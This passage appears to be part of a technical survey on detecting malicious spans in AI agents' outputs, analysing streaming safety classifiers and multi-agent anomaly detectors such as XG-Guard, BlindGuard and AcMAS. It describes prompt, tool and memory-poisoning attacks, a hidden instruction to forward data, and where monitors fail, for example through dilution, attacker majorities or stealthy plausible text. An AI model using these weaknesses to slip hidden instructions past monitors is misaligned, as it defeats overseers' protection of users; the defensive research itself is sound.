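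### Copying the label to every token

The simplest solution is to give every token the label of its response. In the running example, all 500 tokens then count as malicious, and 490 of these labels are wrong.

These errors don't cancel out, because a detector can learn to flag any word that is more common in malicious responses. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of malicious and benign responses, and attackers mostly chose tasks about payments. The word "invoice" might appear 300 times in the malicious responses and 100 times in the benign ones, always in harmless sentences. Three-quarters of its copied labels would be "malicious", so a detector that looked only at the word should give it a 0.75 probability of being malicious.

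A detector trained on complete responses can also fail when it has to judge unfinished ones. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on complete responses and ran it after every new token. It caught 98.4% of harmful responses but also flagged 36.8% of benign ones, even though it needed ten high scores to flag a response. A model of the same size trained on both response and token labels caught 97.2% of harmful responses and flagged only 2.3% of benign ones.

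### Responses as bags of tokens

Multiple-instance learning treats a response as a bag of tokens and uses a label only for the bag. In its usual form, a bag is malicious if at least one token is:

$$Y=\max_{1\le i\le n}y_i.$$

The label $Y$ of each response (the bag) is known, but the token labels $y_i$ are not. In a benign 500-token response, every token label must be 0, while in a malicious one at least one must be 1, and the probe has to learn which during training. The MultiMax probe applies this rule by taking the highest token score for each head.

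A detector can classify a response correctly without finding the whole malicious span. If every malicious response in the training data contained the word "forward" and no benign one did, the detector could classify every training response from that word alone and never learn to recognise the attacker's address.

Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, use multiple-instance learning in OutGuard, a detector for models that accept both images and text. OutGuard combines the activations $h_i$ of the response's tokens through gated attention:

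$$a_i=\frac{\exp\bigl(w^\top(\tanh(Vh_i)\odot\sigma(Uh_i))\bigr)}{\sum_{j=1}^n\exp\bigl(w^\top(\tanh(Vh_j)\odot\sigma(Uh_j))\bigr)},\qquad z=\sum_{i=1}^n a_ih_i.$$

Training sets the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the vector $w$. The function $\sigma$ produces numbers between 0 and 1, and the symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so $\sigma(Uh_i)$ acts as a gate that can turn off parts of $\tanh(Vh_i)$. A linear layer with weights $c$ then classifies $z$. Since

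$$c\cdot z=\sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,(c\cdot h_i),$$

the result is a weighted average of token scores. For localisation, the products $a_i(c\cdot h_i)$ would be more useful than the weights $a_i$ alone. The weights add up to 1 in every response, so some tokens get high weights even when nothing is wrong.

Li and Zhan depart from the usual rule by treating a bag as harmful when a "sufficient number" of its tokens are. This makes sense for an openly harmful answer, in which a third of the words may be harmful, but ten tokens out of 500 may not be enough to make the bag count as harmful. Their training also makes the representations of the 30% of tokens with the highest weights more alike. In the running example, this would group the ten malicious tokens with at least 140 benign ones. A defender could use a smaller share, since 5% raised the sum of the two error rates only from 13.0 to 13.8 percentage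 points. Another part of the training favours concentrated weights, which should help with short spans.

On outputs from Qwen 3.5, OutGuard missed 1.2% of harmful responses and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. On unfamiliar datasets, these rates rose to 2.6% and 25.6%. It also blocked 63.2% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as those in XSTest, though the detectors Li and Zhan compared it with blocked more. These figures measure performance on whole responses, not whether the tokens with the highest weights were the harmful ones.

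### Finding the first unsafe token

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team turned response labels into token labels. The team cut off a harmful response after each token and had several language models continue it. A token failed this check if Qwen3Guard-Gen, a classifier for whole responses, judged at least 85% of the completed versions unsafe or controversial. This threshold matched human judgements well in a pilot.

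The check can blame harmless tokens, because a harmful request often leads to a harmful continuation whatever the first few words are. A larger language model therefore also judged the text up to each suspected token, with instructions not to guess what would follow. If $b$ is the first token that failed both checks, the labels are

$$y_t=\begin{cases}0,&t<b,\\1,&t\ge b,\end{cases}$$

where 1 stands for the response's original label, "unsafe" or "controversial". The team trained Qwen3Guard-Stream on these labels to score each token as a model writes.

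This labelling suits a system that stops the response at the first alarm, because the user never sees the later tokens. It also correctly describes the text so far, since a response that has already given dangerous advice is still unsafe if the next sentence is harmless.

The method is poorly suited to localising a short span. If the malicious span in the running example covers tokens 201 to 210 and the instruction becomes recognisable at token 204, the method would label tokens 204 to 500 as unsafe, although 290 of them are benign. The IoU with the true span would be $7/300\approx0.02$, about the same as for marking the whole response. A detector that learned these labels perfectly could find roughly where the span starts but not where it ends.

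The Qwen team tested how well Qwen3Guard-Stream finds where unsafe content starts. Human annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in each of 813 responses, rather than the first token, because people often disagree about individual tokens. The first token that the detector flagged was in the marked sentence in almost 86% of cases. The team had removed responses on which the annotators disagreed, which probably made the test easier. Detection was slower in another 569 examples that included a model's reasoning, of which only 66.8% were detected within 128 tokens.

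Qwen3Guard's safety policy covers nine categories, including violence, illegal acts and the disclosure of personal information. One of the nine, attempts to override a model's instructions, applies only to user prompts. A response containing a hidden instruction for another agent could therefore be classified as safe unless the instruction fell into one of the other categories. To detect such instructions reliably, a defender would need a different policy and new training data, as well as labels that end where the malicious instruction ends.

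### Labelling words in harmful sentences

Li and colleagues labelled every noun, verb and adjective in the harmful sentences of FineHarm, their dataset of about 12,800 harmful and 16,200 benign responses.

To compare this rule with the two methods they had rejected, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of their detector, the Streaming Content Monitor, on the labels each one produced. The table shows how each resulting detector classified whole responses.

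| Words labelled as harmful | Harmful responses caught | Benign responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Words whose probability differs greatly between an aligned and an uncensored model | 99.2% | 17.4% |
| Words that a language model deletes to make the response harmless | 91.0% | 5.6% |
| Nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences | 98.0% | 2.1% |

The rule based on parts of speech gave the best verdicts, but this doesn't show that it labelled the right words. It labels about a third of the words in a harmful response, which gives the detector many chances to raise an alarm. It also copies a sentence's label to its words, so in "Prices rose 4% in March, so forward the contract to this address", it would label "prices" and "rose" as harmful along with "forward".

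The Streaming Content Monitor raises an alarm once $k$ tokens have scored above a threshold, wherever they occur in the response. Increasing $k$ from 1 to 10 raised the share of alarms that were correct from about 84% to 98%, but lowered the share of harmful responses caught from about 99% to 91%. The main tests used $k=4$, a count that a ten-token span could easily reach.

Because the count never resets, false alarms become more likely in longer responses. Qwen3Guard-Stream avoids much of this problem by requiring two flagged tokens in a row. The table compares the two rules on benign text, assuming each token independently has a 0.2% chance of passing the threshold.

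| Alarm rule | False alarms in 500 tokens | False alarms in 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Four flagged tokens anywhere | 1.9% | 99% |
| Two flagged tokens in a row | 0.2% | 2% |

Real errors often occur next to each other, so requiring two in a row would help less than this calculation suggests.

The monitor's training also uses the response's label. A second part of the model estimates the probability $c_{\text{resp}}$ that the complete response is harmful. With $c_{\max}$ as the highest token score, the training penalty is

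$$L_{\text{logic}}=-\log\bigl(1-c_{\text{resp}}+c_{\text{resp}}\,c_{\max}\bigr).$$

If $c_{\text{resp}}$ is close to 1, the penalty is small only when at least one token has a high score, as in multiple-instance learning. If $c_{\text{resp}}$ is close to 0, the penalty is near zero regardless of the token scores, so it does not keep scores low in benign responses.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues gave the token labels no weight in training. Performance dropped, and they concluded that response-level information alone causes frequent false alarms. Based on the formula, a simpler explanation may be that nothing in that version penalised high token scores in benign text. A penalty that worked in both directions might have done better.

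On average, the monitor classified a response after processing only the first 18% of it. Harmful words in FineHarm are common and evenly spread, so some usually appear early. The hidden instruction in the running example occurs only once, and no detector can find it until the agent has written it.

### Reading token scores from sparse features

*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids token labels by using a sparse autoencoder. This network turns an activation into a much longer vector with few nonzero entries, from which it can approximately reconstruct the activation. The entries, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts.

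NExT-Guard takes features from the activations of Qwen3Guard-Gen, the classifier for whole responses. For each feature $j$, it records the highest value at any token in a response, and then compares these values between unsafe and safe responses:

$$s_j=\frac{\mu_j^{\text{unsafe}}-\mu_j^{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_j^{\text{unsafe}}+\sigma_j^{\text{safe}}}.$$

The symbols $\mu$ and $\sigma$ stand for the mean and standard deviation. The method keeps the features with the highest $s_j$, typically 32 of them, and gives token $t$ the score

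$$c_t=\sum_{j\in S}s_j\,v_j(t),$$

where $S$ is the set of selected features and $v_j(t)$ is the value of feature $j$ at that token.

Taking the highest value avoids dilution, but that value tends to increase with response length. In FineHarm, harmful responses average 416 words and benign ones 216. On data like these, a feature unrelated to harm could get a high $s_j$ because it had more chances to be active in the longer harmful responses. Comparing responses of similar length would reduce this risk.

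Fang and colleagues call the method training-free because it can reuse published autoencoders, although they describe training one for their experiments. The table compares the method's F1 scores on harmful responses with those of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, which had the best average among the other streaming detectors.

| Test set | NExT-Guard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 88.8% | 63.7% |
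| BeaverTails | 81.2% | 84.6% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 82.9% | 82.7% |
| Average | 84.3% | 77.0% |

The higher average comes almost entirely from SafeRLHF, and scores on that collection vary greatly between studies. Fang and colleagues report an F1 of 63.2% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen, while *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.2% for Qwen3Guard at the same size. The two studies may have used different samples or labels, so the advantage on SafeRLHF is weak evidence that NExT-Guard is better in general.

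Fang and colleagues also had people mark the unsafe tokens in 300 responses, which they chose because the unsafe parts were easy to locate. The positions of NExT-Guard's first alarms were distributed similarly to those of the first marked tokens, while Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to raise alarms too early. But similar distributions don't prove the alarms were in the right places. If the unsafe text starts 20% of the way through one response and 80% through another, a detector that swapped the two positions would match the distribution perfectly and be wrong both times. The Qwen team's test is stronger evidence on this point because it compared positions within each response.

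To detect hidden instructions, a defender could select new autoencoder features by comparing malicious and benign agent responses, without labeling individual tokens. This might work if the autoencoder has a feature for instructions addressed to another agent, but a benign request between agents could activate it too. Fang and colleagues leave agent systems to future work.

### Instability and false alarms

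Yu and colleagues object that a token contains too little meaning to judge reliably. They argue that checking every token leads to unstable decisions, frequent false alarms and too many calls to the detector. SentGuard instead checks the text so far at the end of each sentence and holds the new sentence back until the check is complete. Across five collections of harmful and harmless responses, it caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and flagged 7.41% of safe responses at some point.

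Their comparison with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream gives only partial support to the objection.

| Test set | Caught within two sentences: SentGuard | Caught within two sentences: Qwen3Guard-Stream | Safe responses flagged: SentGuard | Safe responses flagged: Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 76.6% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| SafeRLHF | 98.3% | 92.0% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
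| XSTest | 92.3% | 89.7% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 52.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

SentGuard caught more unsafe responses than the token-level detector, Qwen3Guard-Stream, on all four collections, but Qwen3Guard-Stream had fewer false alarms on two of them and almost the same number on SafeRLHF. On WildGuardTest, SentGuard had caught 94.4% of unsafe responses after six sentences and Qwen3Guard-Stream 67.3%, so speed alone doesn't explain the difference in detection. The two detectors also differ in training data and base model, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from checking sentences rather than tokens.

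Waiting for the end of a sentence helps the detector catch hidden instructions whose first words look harmless, but its verdict then also covers any finding in the same sentence. When one agent writes to another, the software can usually hold back the whole message, so the detector can read all of it before scoring the tokens.

Verdicts on individual tokens also don't have to be unstable, since each token's activations reflect earlier words and averaging over a window smooths out isolated errors. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training a detector to track how risk develops over a response. Training starts with the response's label copied to every token, then gradually replaces those labels with targets based on the detector's own scores.

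After each pass through the training data, the method looks at where the risk $p_t$ rose in a harmful response. It divides each rise by the total of all rises and adds up the results, which gives a curve $c_t$ that climbs from near 0 to 1. The next target for token $t$ is

$$q_t=\beta+(1-\beta)\,c_t.$$

The weight $\beta$ starts at 1 and decreases during training. Targets for benign responses are always 0. The table shows an invented harmful response of five tokens.

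| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in the previous pass | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Target with $\beta=1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Target with $\beta=0.5$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1 | 1 |
| Target with $\beta=0$ | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

The harmless opening thus gradually loses its malicious label. But because the detector's own predictions shape its later targets, its mistakes can persist. If the first pass makes the risk score rise at an unusual company name instead of at the malicious instruction, later targets will reinforce that error.

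ADTGuard's training also penalises any fall in predicted risk from one token to the next. This makes the verdict more stable, but a false rise at an odd word can then persist to the end of the response. Under the rule that requires two flagged tokens in a row, the same rise would not trigger a detection if the next token scored low. Wei and colleagues report that ADTGuard matches or beats leading detectors on five benchmarks, all of which cover harmful content.

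Like Qwen3Guard's labels, the targets stay high after the harmful part ends, so the risk level can't show where a short span stops. A defender could instead score each token by how much the risk rises at that token, although ADTGuard's published method uses these rises only to set training targets. In the running example, an ideal detector's risk would rise during the ten malicious tokens and stay level over the 290 benign tokens that follow.

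## Comparing each agent's tokens with the rest of the group

In a multi-agent system, a defender can also compare an agent's response with what the other agents wrote. If eight agents discuss the same question and one keeps asking for personal data, a detector may be able to flag the difference even if it wasn't trained on any attacks. Methods that do this use graph anomaly detection, which looks for members of a network that differ from the rest.

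### From a conversation to a graph

Each agent is a node in the graph, and each communication link is an edge. The matrix $A$ records the links, with $A_{ij}=1$ if agent $j$ sends its response to agent $i$ and 0 otherwise. The pattern of links is called the topology. In a chain, each agent passes its response to the next. In a star, one central agent is linked to all the others, and a tree branches out from a single agent. The experiments below also use random links.

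The agents usually work in rounds, with each agent reading the responses of the agents linked to it and writing a new response. After each round, the detector converts the responses into vectors, gives each agent an anomaly score and disconnects the suspicious agents before the next round.

A graph neural network computes a new vector for each node from the node's own vector and those of its neighbours. This lets the detector take into account what an agent has read. For example, a sudden change of subject is less surprising if a neighbour changed the subject first.

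### Detectors with one embedding per response

In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a graph network on conversations with known attackers. G-Safeguard represents each agent by an embedding of its responses so far and each link by an embedding of the messages sent over it. The network outputs the probability that an agent is under attack. G-Safeguard then removes the outgoing links of flagged agents, so other agents no longer receive their messages.

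Wang and colleagues measured attack success as the share of agents that behave maliciously or answer incorrectly, so honest mistakes count too. In one test, randomly linked DeepSeek-V3 agents answered questions from CSQA, a test of common sense, while some agents spread false answers. Attack success was about 24% before the agents exchanged messages. After three rounds, it was 76.3% without a defence and 32.2% with G-Safeguard, so the detector stopped most of the spread.

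A G-Safeguard detector trained on groups of eight agents also worked in larger ones, reducing attack success among 65 agents from 50.8% to 11.5%. But when the attack came through tools and the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, attack success was 3 to 8 percentage points higher with G-Safeguard than without it in all four topologies.

Labelled attacks are hard to get, and new attacks may look different. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, therefore trained a detector on normal conversations only. BlindGuard computes one embedding $x_i$ for each response with SentenceBERT, a model that turns text into vectors. It joins this embedding to the average embedding of the agent's neighbours and the average for the whole group, and a small neural network converts the result into a vector $z_i$. The anomaly score is the negative average similarity to all $N$ agents:

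$$s_i=-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\cos(z_i,z_j).$$

To create artificial attackers for training, Miao and colleagues add noise to the embeddings of some normal agents:

$$\tilde x_i=x_i+\alpha\,\lVert x_i\rVert\,u_i.$$

Here $u_i$ is a random unit vector and $\alpha=0.8$. Training makes normal agents' vectors similar to one another and different from the noisy ones.

This noise changes the embedding far more than a short malicious span does. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to $x_i$, so the noisy embedding has a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{1+0.8^2}\approx0.78$ with the original, whereas the malicious span in the running example only lowered it to 0.9998. BlindGuard therefore learns to recognise responses that are odd as a whole, and its training doesn't teach it to detect ten odd tokens in an otherwise normal response.

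Training without attacks helped BlindGuard detect unfamiliar ones. Miao and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on prompt attacks and tested it on memory attacks. Its AUROC was 60 to 64%, depending on the topology, compared with 73 to 79% for BlindGuard. When they told attackers to imitate the reasoning behind the correct answer while arguing for a wrong one, BlindGuard's AUROC stayed between 76 and 84%, about the same as for ordinary prompt attacks.

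### How XG-Guard adds tokens

XG-Guard, the detector by Pan and colleagues, also trains on normal conversations but computes embeddings for both the whole response $R_i$ and each of its tokens $t_{i,j}$:

$$x_i^s=\mathrm{SentenceBERT}(R_i),\qquad x_{i,j}^t=\mathrm{SentenceBERT}(t_{i,j}).$$

The superscript $s$ stands for the sentence level, which here means the whole response, and $t$ for the token level. A graph network then adds information from neighbouring agents:

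$$h_i^s=\mathrm{GNN}^s(x_i^s,A)+x_i^s.$$

The second term, called a skip connection, adds the agent's own embedding back. Without it, repeated mixing with benign neighbours could make an attacker's embedding look like theirs.

At the token level, XG-Guard first adds the response's embedding to every token, giving $x'_{i,j}=x_{i,j}^t+x_i^s$. Responses differ in length, but the graph network needs one vector per agent, so it receives the average $\bar x'_i$ of these token vectors. XG-Guard then adds the network's output to each token:

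$$h_{i,j}^t=\mathrm{GNN}^t(\bar x'_i,A)+x'_{i,j}.$$

Next it computes the theme of the conversation, which is the average over all $N$ agents. With $T_i$ as the number of tokens in agent $i$'s response, the two themes are

$$p^s=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N h_i^s,\qquad p^t=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac1{T_i}\sum_{j=1}^{T_i}h_{i,j}^t.$$

Because the theme comes from the conversation itself, the detector doesn't need a fixed idea of what normal agents talk about. An agent's two scores are its distances from the themes:

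$$s_i^s=\mathrm{dist}(h_i^s,p^s),\qquad s_i^t=\frac1{T_i}\sum_{j=1}^{T_i}\mathrm{dist}(h_{i,j}^t,p^t).$$

XG-Guard standardises both sets of scores, which gives $\hat s^s$ and $\hat s^t$, and combines them:

$$s_i=\hat s_i^s+\mathrm{Cov}(\hat s^s,\hat s^t)\,\hat s_i^t.$$

The covariance is positive if agents with high sentence scores also tend to have high token scores, and negative if they tend to have low ones. A negative covariance reverses the sign of the token scores. For example, if the covariance is −0.6, an agent with a sentence score of 1.5 and a token score of −1 gets a final score of 2.1. Pan and colleagues include this step because a few very unusual tokens can pull the token theme towards the attackers, making the benign agents seem to deviate from it.

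For training, XG-Guard compares each agent with the theme of its own conversation and with the theme of another conversation chosen at random. The second comparison stands in for an attacker who departs from the subject. If $s^{\text{pos}}$ and $s^{\text{neg}}$ measure how well the agents fit the two themes, training minimises

$$L=-\sum_k\bigl[\log s_k^{\text{pos}}+\alpha\log(1-s_k^{\text{neg}})\bigr].$$

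In this formula, $\alpha$ sets the weight of the mismatched pairs. It was at most 0.0001 in the experiments, so these pairs have little influence unless their fit score is almost perfect. Training therefore mostly pulls agents towards the theme of their own conversation.

To explain a verdict, XG-Guard gives each token the score

$$e_{i,j}=\mathrm{Cov}(\hat s^s,\hat s^t)\,\mathrm{dist}(h_{i,j}^t,p^t).$$

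These scores explain only the token part of the verdict. If an agent's final score is high because of its sentence score, no token accounts for it.

### Results on six kinds of attack

Pan and colleagues tested XG-Guard in six settings, mainly on GPT-4o-mini agents. Three settings used altered system prompts and questions from CSQA, MMLU and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems. A fourth used tool attacks from InjecAgent. In the other two, attackers planted false records in an agent's memory, using either CSQA or the PoisonRAG dataset.

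The table shows the AUROC for telling attackers from benign agents, averaged over the four topologies.

| Attack | G-Safeguard (trained on attacks) | BlindGuard | XG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, CSQA | 99.6% | 77.9% | 89.7% |
| Prompts, MMLU | 99.0% | 83.2% | 93.2% |
| Prompts, GSM8K | 98.8% | 66.6% | 97.8% |
| Tools, InjecAgent | 99.4% | 85.8% | 99.2% |
| Memory, PoisonRAG | 99.2% | 81.3% | 99.2% |
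| Memory, CSQA | 95.8% | 74.3% | 93.8% |

XG-Guard did better than BlindGuard in all 24 combinations of attack and topology. It nearly matched G-Safeguard on four of the six attacks without being trained on any. For prompt attacks on CSQA, its AUROC was 87.1% in the chain topology and 89.8% in the tree, slightly below the 90% that the paper says it exceeds in every setting.

Better detection reduced attack success by very different amounts. The next table shows attack success after three rounds, again averaged over the topologies.

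| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, CSQA | 40.2% | 18.8% | 24.3% | 22.5% |
| Prompts, MMLU | 36.8% | 18.2% | 21.7% | 20.6% |
| Prompts, GSM8K | 15.4% | 7.9% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| Tools, InjecAgent | 41.4% | 7.2% | 15.0% | 7.3% |
| Memory, PoisonRAG | 22.3% | 4.5% | 11.4% | 4.3% |
| Memory, CSQA | 25.1% | 5.4% | 14.4% | 2.1% |

On CSQA with prompt attacks, XG-Guard's AUROC was almost 12 percentage points higher than BlindGuard's, but the attack success rate was less than two points lower. The rate was still 18.8% with G-Safeguard, which had nearly perfect detection. Much of the remaining rate probably reflects honest mistakes, which no detector of attackers can prevent. XG-Guard's advantage over BlindGuard is clearer for tool and memory attacks.

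None of these settings tests short malicious spans separately, and Pan and colleagues don't break down their results by span length. The results therefore show that XG-Guard is good at finding agents that behave differently from the group, but not how few differing tokens it can detect.

### Token scores that point the wrong way

Pan and colleagues tested two simpler versions to find out what the tokens contribute. One removed the token level, and the other replaced the covariance step with a plain average of the sentence and token scores. The table shows the AUROC in the tree topology.

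| Attack | Full system | Without tokens | Plain average of both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, CSQA | 89.78% | 80.44% | 78.13% |
| Prompts, MMLU | 92.00% | 77.96% | 67.11% |
| Prompts, GSM8K | 97.33% | 87.56% | 61.07% |
| Tools, InjecAgent | 99.56% | 90.67% | 48.27% |
| Memory, PoisonRAG | 99.11% | 94.67% | 96.00% |
| Memory, CSQA | 92.89% | 87.91% | 78.13% |

For tool attacks, adding token scores to the sentence scores lowered the detector's AUROC from 90.67% to 48.27%, slightly worse than guessing. If both scores were normally distributed with the same spread and the token scores were pure noise, their average would still have an AUROC of about 82%. The larger drop suggests that attackers' tokens were closer to the theme than those of benign agents, the reverse of what the detector assumes. Alternatively, the token scores could have been noise with a much larger spread that outweighed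 the sentence scores, in which case they would have been no better than guessing on their own. The AUROC was also 47 to 48% in the other three topologies, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one test.

The full system's 99.56% therefore depends on the covariance step, which can recover the information in reversed scores by flipping them. Whether the step flips them depends on the sentence scores. This worked in these tests because the sentence scores already separated attackers from benign agents quite well.

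A hidden instruction is the case in which the sentence scores are least likely to help. Suppose that the token scores single out the attacker in a group of $N$ agents and are equal for everyone else. Standardised within the conversation, they are $\sqrt{N-1}$ for the attacker and $-1/\sqrt{N-1}$ for each of the others. If the attacker's standardised sentence score is $a$, the covariance is $a/\sqrt{N-1}$, and the attacker's final score is

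$$a+\frac{a}{\sqrt{N-1}}\sqrt{N-1}=2a.$$

If the response looks average as a whole, $a$ is zero and the perfect token evidence has no effect. If the response looks more normal than average, $a$ is negative and the token evidence makes the attacker seem even safer. The published method standardises scores over a batch of conversations, so the weight on token scores can also depend on other attacks in the batch. If most of those attacks were visible at both the response and token levels, the weight would be positive and might help detect a hidden attack.

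### Dilution in the token score

XG-Guard's token score is also a mean over all tokens. Pan and colleagues give the inner product as an example of a distance, but the paper's appendices don't specify which function the experiments used. If it was the inner product, scoring each token and averaging the results is the same as taking the inner product of the theme with the agent's average token vector. The score then has the same weakness as a linear classifier on a pooled embedding. Another distance, such as the straight-line distance, would not have this equivalence, but averaging would still shrink the effect of a few malicious tokens. If 2% of the tokens were malicious and each was one unit farther from the theme than a benign token, the agent's token score would rise by only 0.02.

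The token level may add even less new information than this suggests. SentenceBERT models usually use mean pooling, so if XG-Guard took its token vectors from the same pass through the model, their average would be the sentence embedding. The paper's formula encodes each token separately, which would avoid this overlap. However, Pan and colleagues attribute one type of error to token vectors absorbing information from nearby words, which implies that the model processed the tokens in context. In that case, some of the token level's benefit could come from having a second graph network rather than from finer detail.

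A defender could keep the token distances but replace their mean with the maximum or the highest-scoring window. They would also need a different way to combine the two levels, because the covariance could still cancel a strong token signal. The paper's ablation doesn't test other aggregation rules.

Dilution doesn't affect the token explanations, because each token keeps its own score. In the published examples, XG-Guard highlights phrases such as "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details". It also highlights some punctuation marks, an error that Pan and colleagues attribute to nearby words. They show only individual examples and don't compare the explanations with human labels, so readers can't tell how often the highlighted tokens are malicious.

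### Three flags and a benign majority

XG-Guard always flags the three agents with the highest scores. BlindGuard does the same in its main tests, and Miao and colleagues explain that exactly three agents were compromised in every test. A defender would not normally know how many agents are compromised. With one attacker in a group of eight, at least two of the three flagged agents would be benign, and with no attacker, all three would be false alarms.

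The fixed number of flags may also affect the AUROC figures. All 24 of XG-Guard's main results are, after rounding, multiples of 1/225, as one would expect if AUROC were calculated from only the three flags in each of 60 eight-agent conversations, rather than from the underlying scores. If the detector correctly flagged $c$ of the 180 attackers, the AUROC would be $0.2+c/225$, so 99.56% would mean 179 correct flags. This is an inference from the published numbers, but Miao and colleagues also mention the three flags when describing their AUROC calculation. If it is right, the figures describe performance at one setting, where the defender knows the number of attackers, rather than across all thresholds.

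Miao and colleagues tested a version of BlindGuard that flags every agent whose score exceeds a fixed threshold. Attack success was about the same as when flagging three agents in five of eight comparisons, and higher in the other three. For memory attacks with random links, for example, it was 15.0% instead of 8.7%. The paper doesn't report how many benign agents this version flagged.

Both detectors also assume that most agents are benign, because they measure how far an agent is from the group. Suppose the benign agents in a group of eight all have the same vector and the attackers all have another, one unit away. With three attackers, the theme is 0.375 from the benign agents and 0.625 from the attackers. With five attackers, the distances are reversed, so the benign agents look anomalous.

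A small group can be just as difficult. The running example has only two agents, and their average is equally far from both, so the theme can show that they differ but not which one is compromised. They are also supposed to differ, since they have different jobs. In most of the experiments above, the agents discussed the same question, so a benign agent had little reason to stand out.

### An activation-based detector

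Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, argue that graph methods assume that an attacker's text is openly malicious and that agents work in synchronised rounds. A stealthy attacker can write plausible text that leads to a wrong conclusion. In one of their examples, the question is whether hertz measure pitch, and the planted text says that pitch also depends on context and harmonics. Many real systems run asynchronously, with each agent starting when its task is ready, so a graph built after a fixed round may contain old messages, or none for some agents.

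Their detector, AcMAS, doesn't use a graph. It takes the final layer's activation for the last token of an agent's response, $h_i$, and scales it to length 1. From normal runs it computes the average $\mu$ of such activations, then measures how far each new one is from it:

$$\delta_i=1-\frac{h_i}{\lVert h_i\rVert}\cdot\mu.$$

AcMAS classifies an agent as compromised if its $\delta_i$ is above a threshold, usually 0.12. It evaluates each agent separately, so it doesn't need a benign majority in the conversation. In synchronous systems, however, it keeps updating $\mu$ with agents it classifies as normal, and an attacker majority can distort this average.

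Xu and colleagues compared AcMAS with G-Safeguard and BlindGuard on five kinds of attack, with all agents running on the open model gpt-oss-20b. The table shows averages over the five.

| Detector | F1, synchronous | False positive rate, synchronous | F1, asynchronous | False positive rate, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 71% | 23% | 43% | 48% |
| BlindGuard | 56% | 33% | 33% | 55% |
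| AcMAS | 94% | 5% | 93% | 6% |

The graph methods did much worse without rounds, which supports the argument about timing. Their F1 scores also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 30 percentage points. In asynchronous systems, AcMAS has a 50-point advantage over G-Safeguard, the better of the two graph methods. The 55-point advantage in the paper's abstract corresponds to a comparison with the average of the two.

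The evidence that graph methods need openly malicious text is weaker. On the stealthy prompt attacks in synchronous systems, G-Safeguard had an AUROC of 92 to 94%, about the same as on the tool and memory attacks. BlindGuard also remained effective when attackers imitated correct reasoning. The comparison did not include XG-Guard, so it is unknown whether AcMAS is better than a graph method that uses tokens.

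AcMAS may succeed partly because the agents' prompts differ. In the paper's example of a memory attack, normal agents are told to answer a query and discuss it, while the attacker's system prompt tells it to use the supplied information and convince the others. Activations also reflect the system prompt, so AcMAS could separate the two groups by their instructions. This would not help if an attacker poisoned the memory and left the prompt alone.

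AcMAS is also sensitive to a change of task. When Xu and colleagues computed the average $\mu$ from 100 normal runs on CSQA and applied it to InjecAgent, AcMAS flagged every benign agent. Adding 100 normal runs from InjecAgent made no difference, and the false positive rate fell to 7% only after 300. They say recomputing $\mu$ from 50 to 100 runs of the new task would be enough. The defender still needs clean runs for each kind of work, access to the model's activations, and some labelled attacks to set the threshold.

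Reading the last token's activation avoids averaging over the response, but may still miss a short malicious span. In the running example, that activation must reflect the ten malicious tokens despite the 290 benign tokens after them. Xu and colleagues didn't vary the length or position of the malicious text. AcMAS also gives one score per response, so it can't show which tokens are responsible.

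### Isolating or correcting a flagged agent

Isolating an agent stops its messages but also removes its work. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, three agents must find the country where the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born. The first identifies J. R. R. Tolkien, the second looks up his birthplace and the third names the country. An attacker has planted a false birthplace in the second agent's memory. If the software isolates this agent, the false answer doesn't spread, but the third agent doesn't receive the birthplace it needs to name the country.

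On HotPotQA, a set of questions that need several such steps, isolation with G-Safeguard reduced the share of tasks that the group finished from 96% to 68%. AcMAS instead moves the compromised agent's activation towards the normal average and has it write the response again:

$$\tilde h_i=h_i+\lambda_i(\mu-h_i).$$

The strength $\lambda_i$ rises from 0 at the detection threshold to 1 for very unusual activations. With this correction, the group finished 96% of the HotPotQA tasks. Xu and colleagues also measured accuracy, because a finished task can still have a wrong answer.

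| Defence | Correct on CSQA | Exact answers on HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.9% | 62.1% |
| Attack, no defence | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| G-Safeguard with isolation | 78.9% | 35.5% |
| BlindGuard with isolation | 73.5% | 33.2% |
| AcMAS with correction | 98.6% | 61.9% |

The formula alone doesn't explain this almost complete recovery. The average $\mu$ contains no information about Tolkien, and at full strength the corrected activation is the same for every question. The correct birthplace must come from the model's weights or from other text in its context. If a poisoned memory entry concerned a private fact, such as the accountant's email address, the correct version might not be in either place.

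## Testing detectors and counting false alarms

XG-Guard's tests always included three compromised agents, but in ordinary use nearly every response is benign, so even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. This problem isn't visible in the scores studies usually report.

### From tokens to responses and tasks

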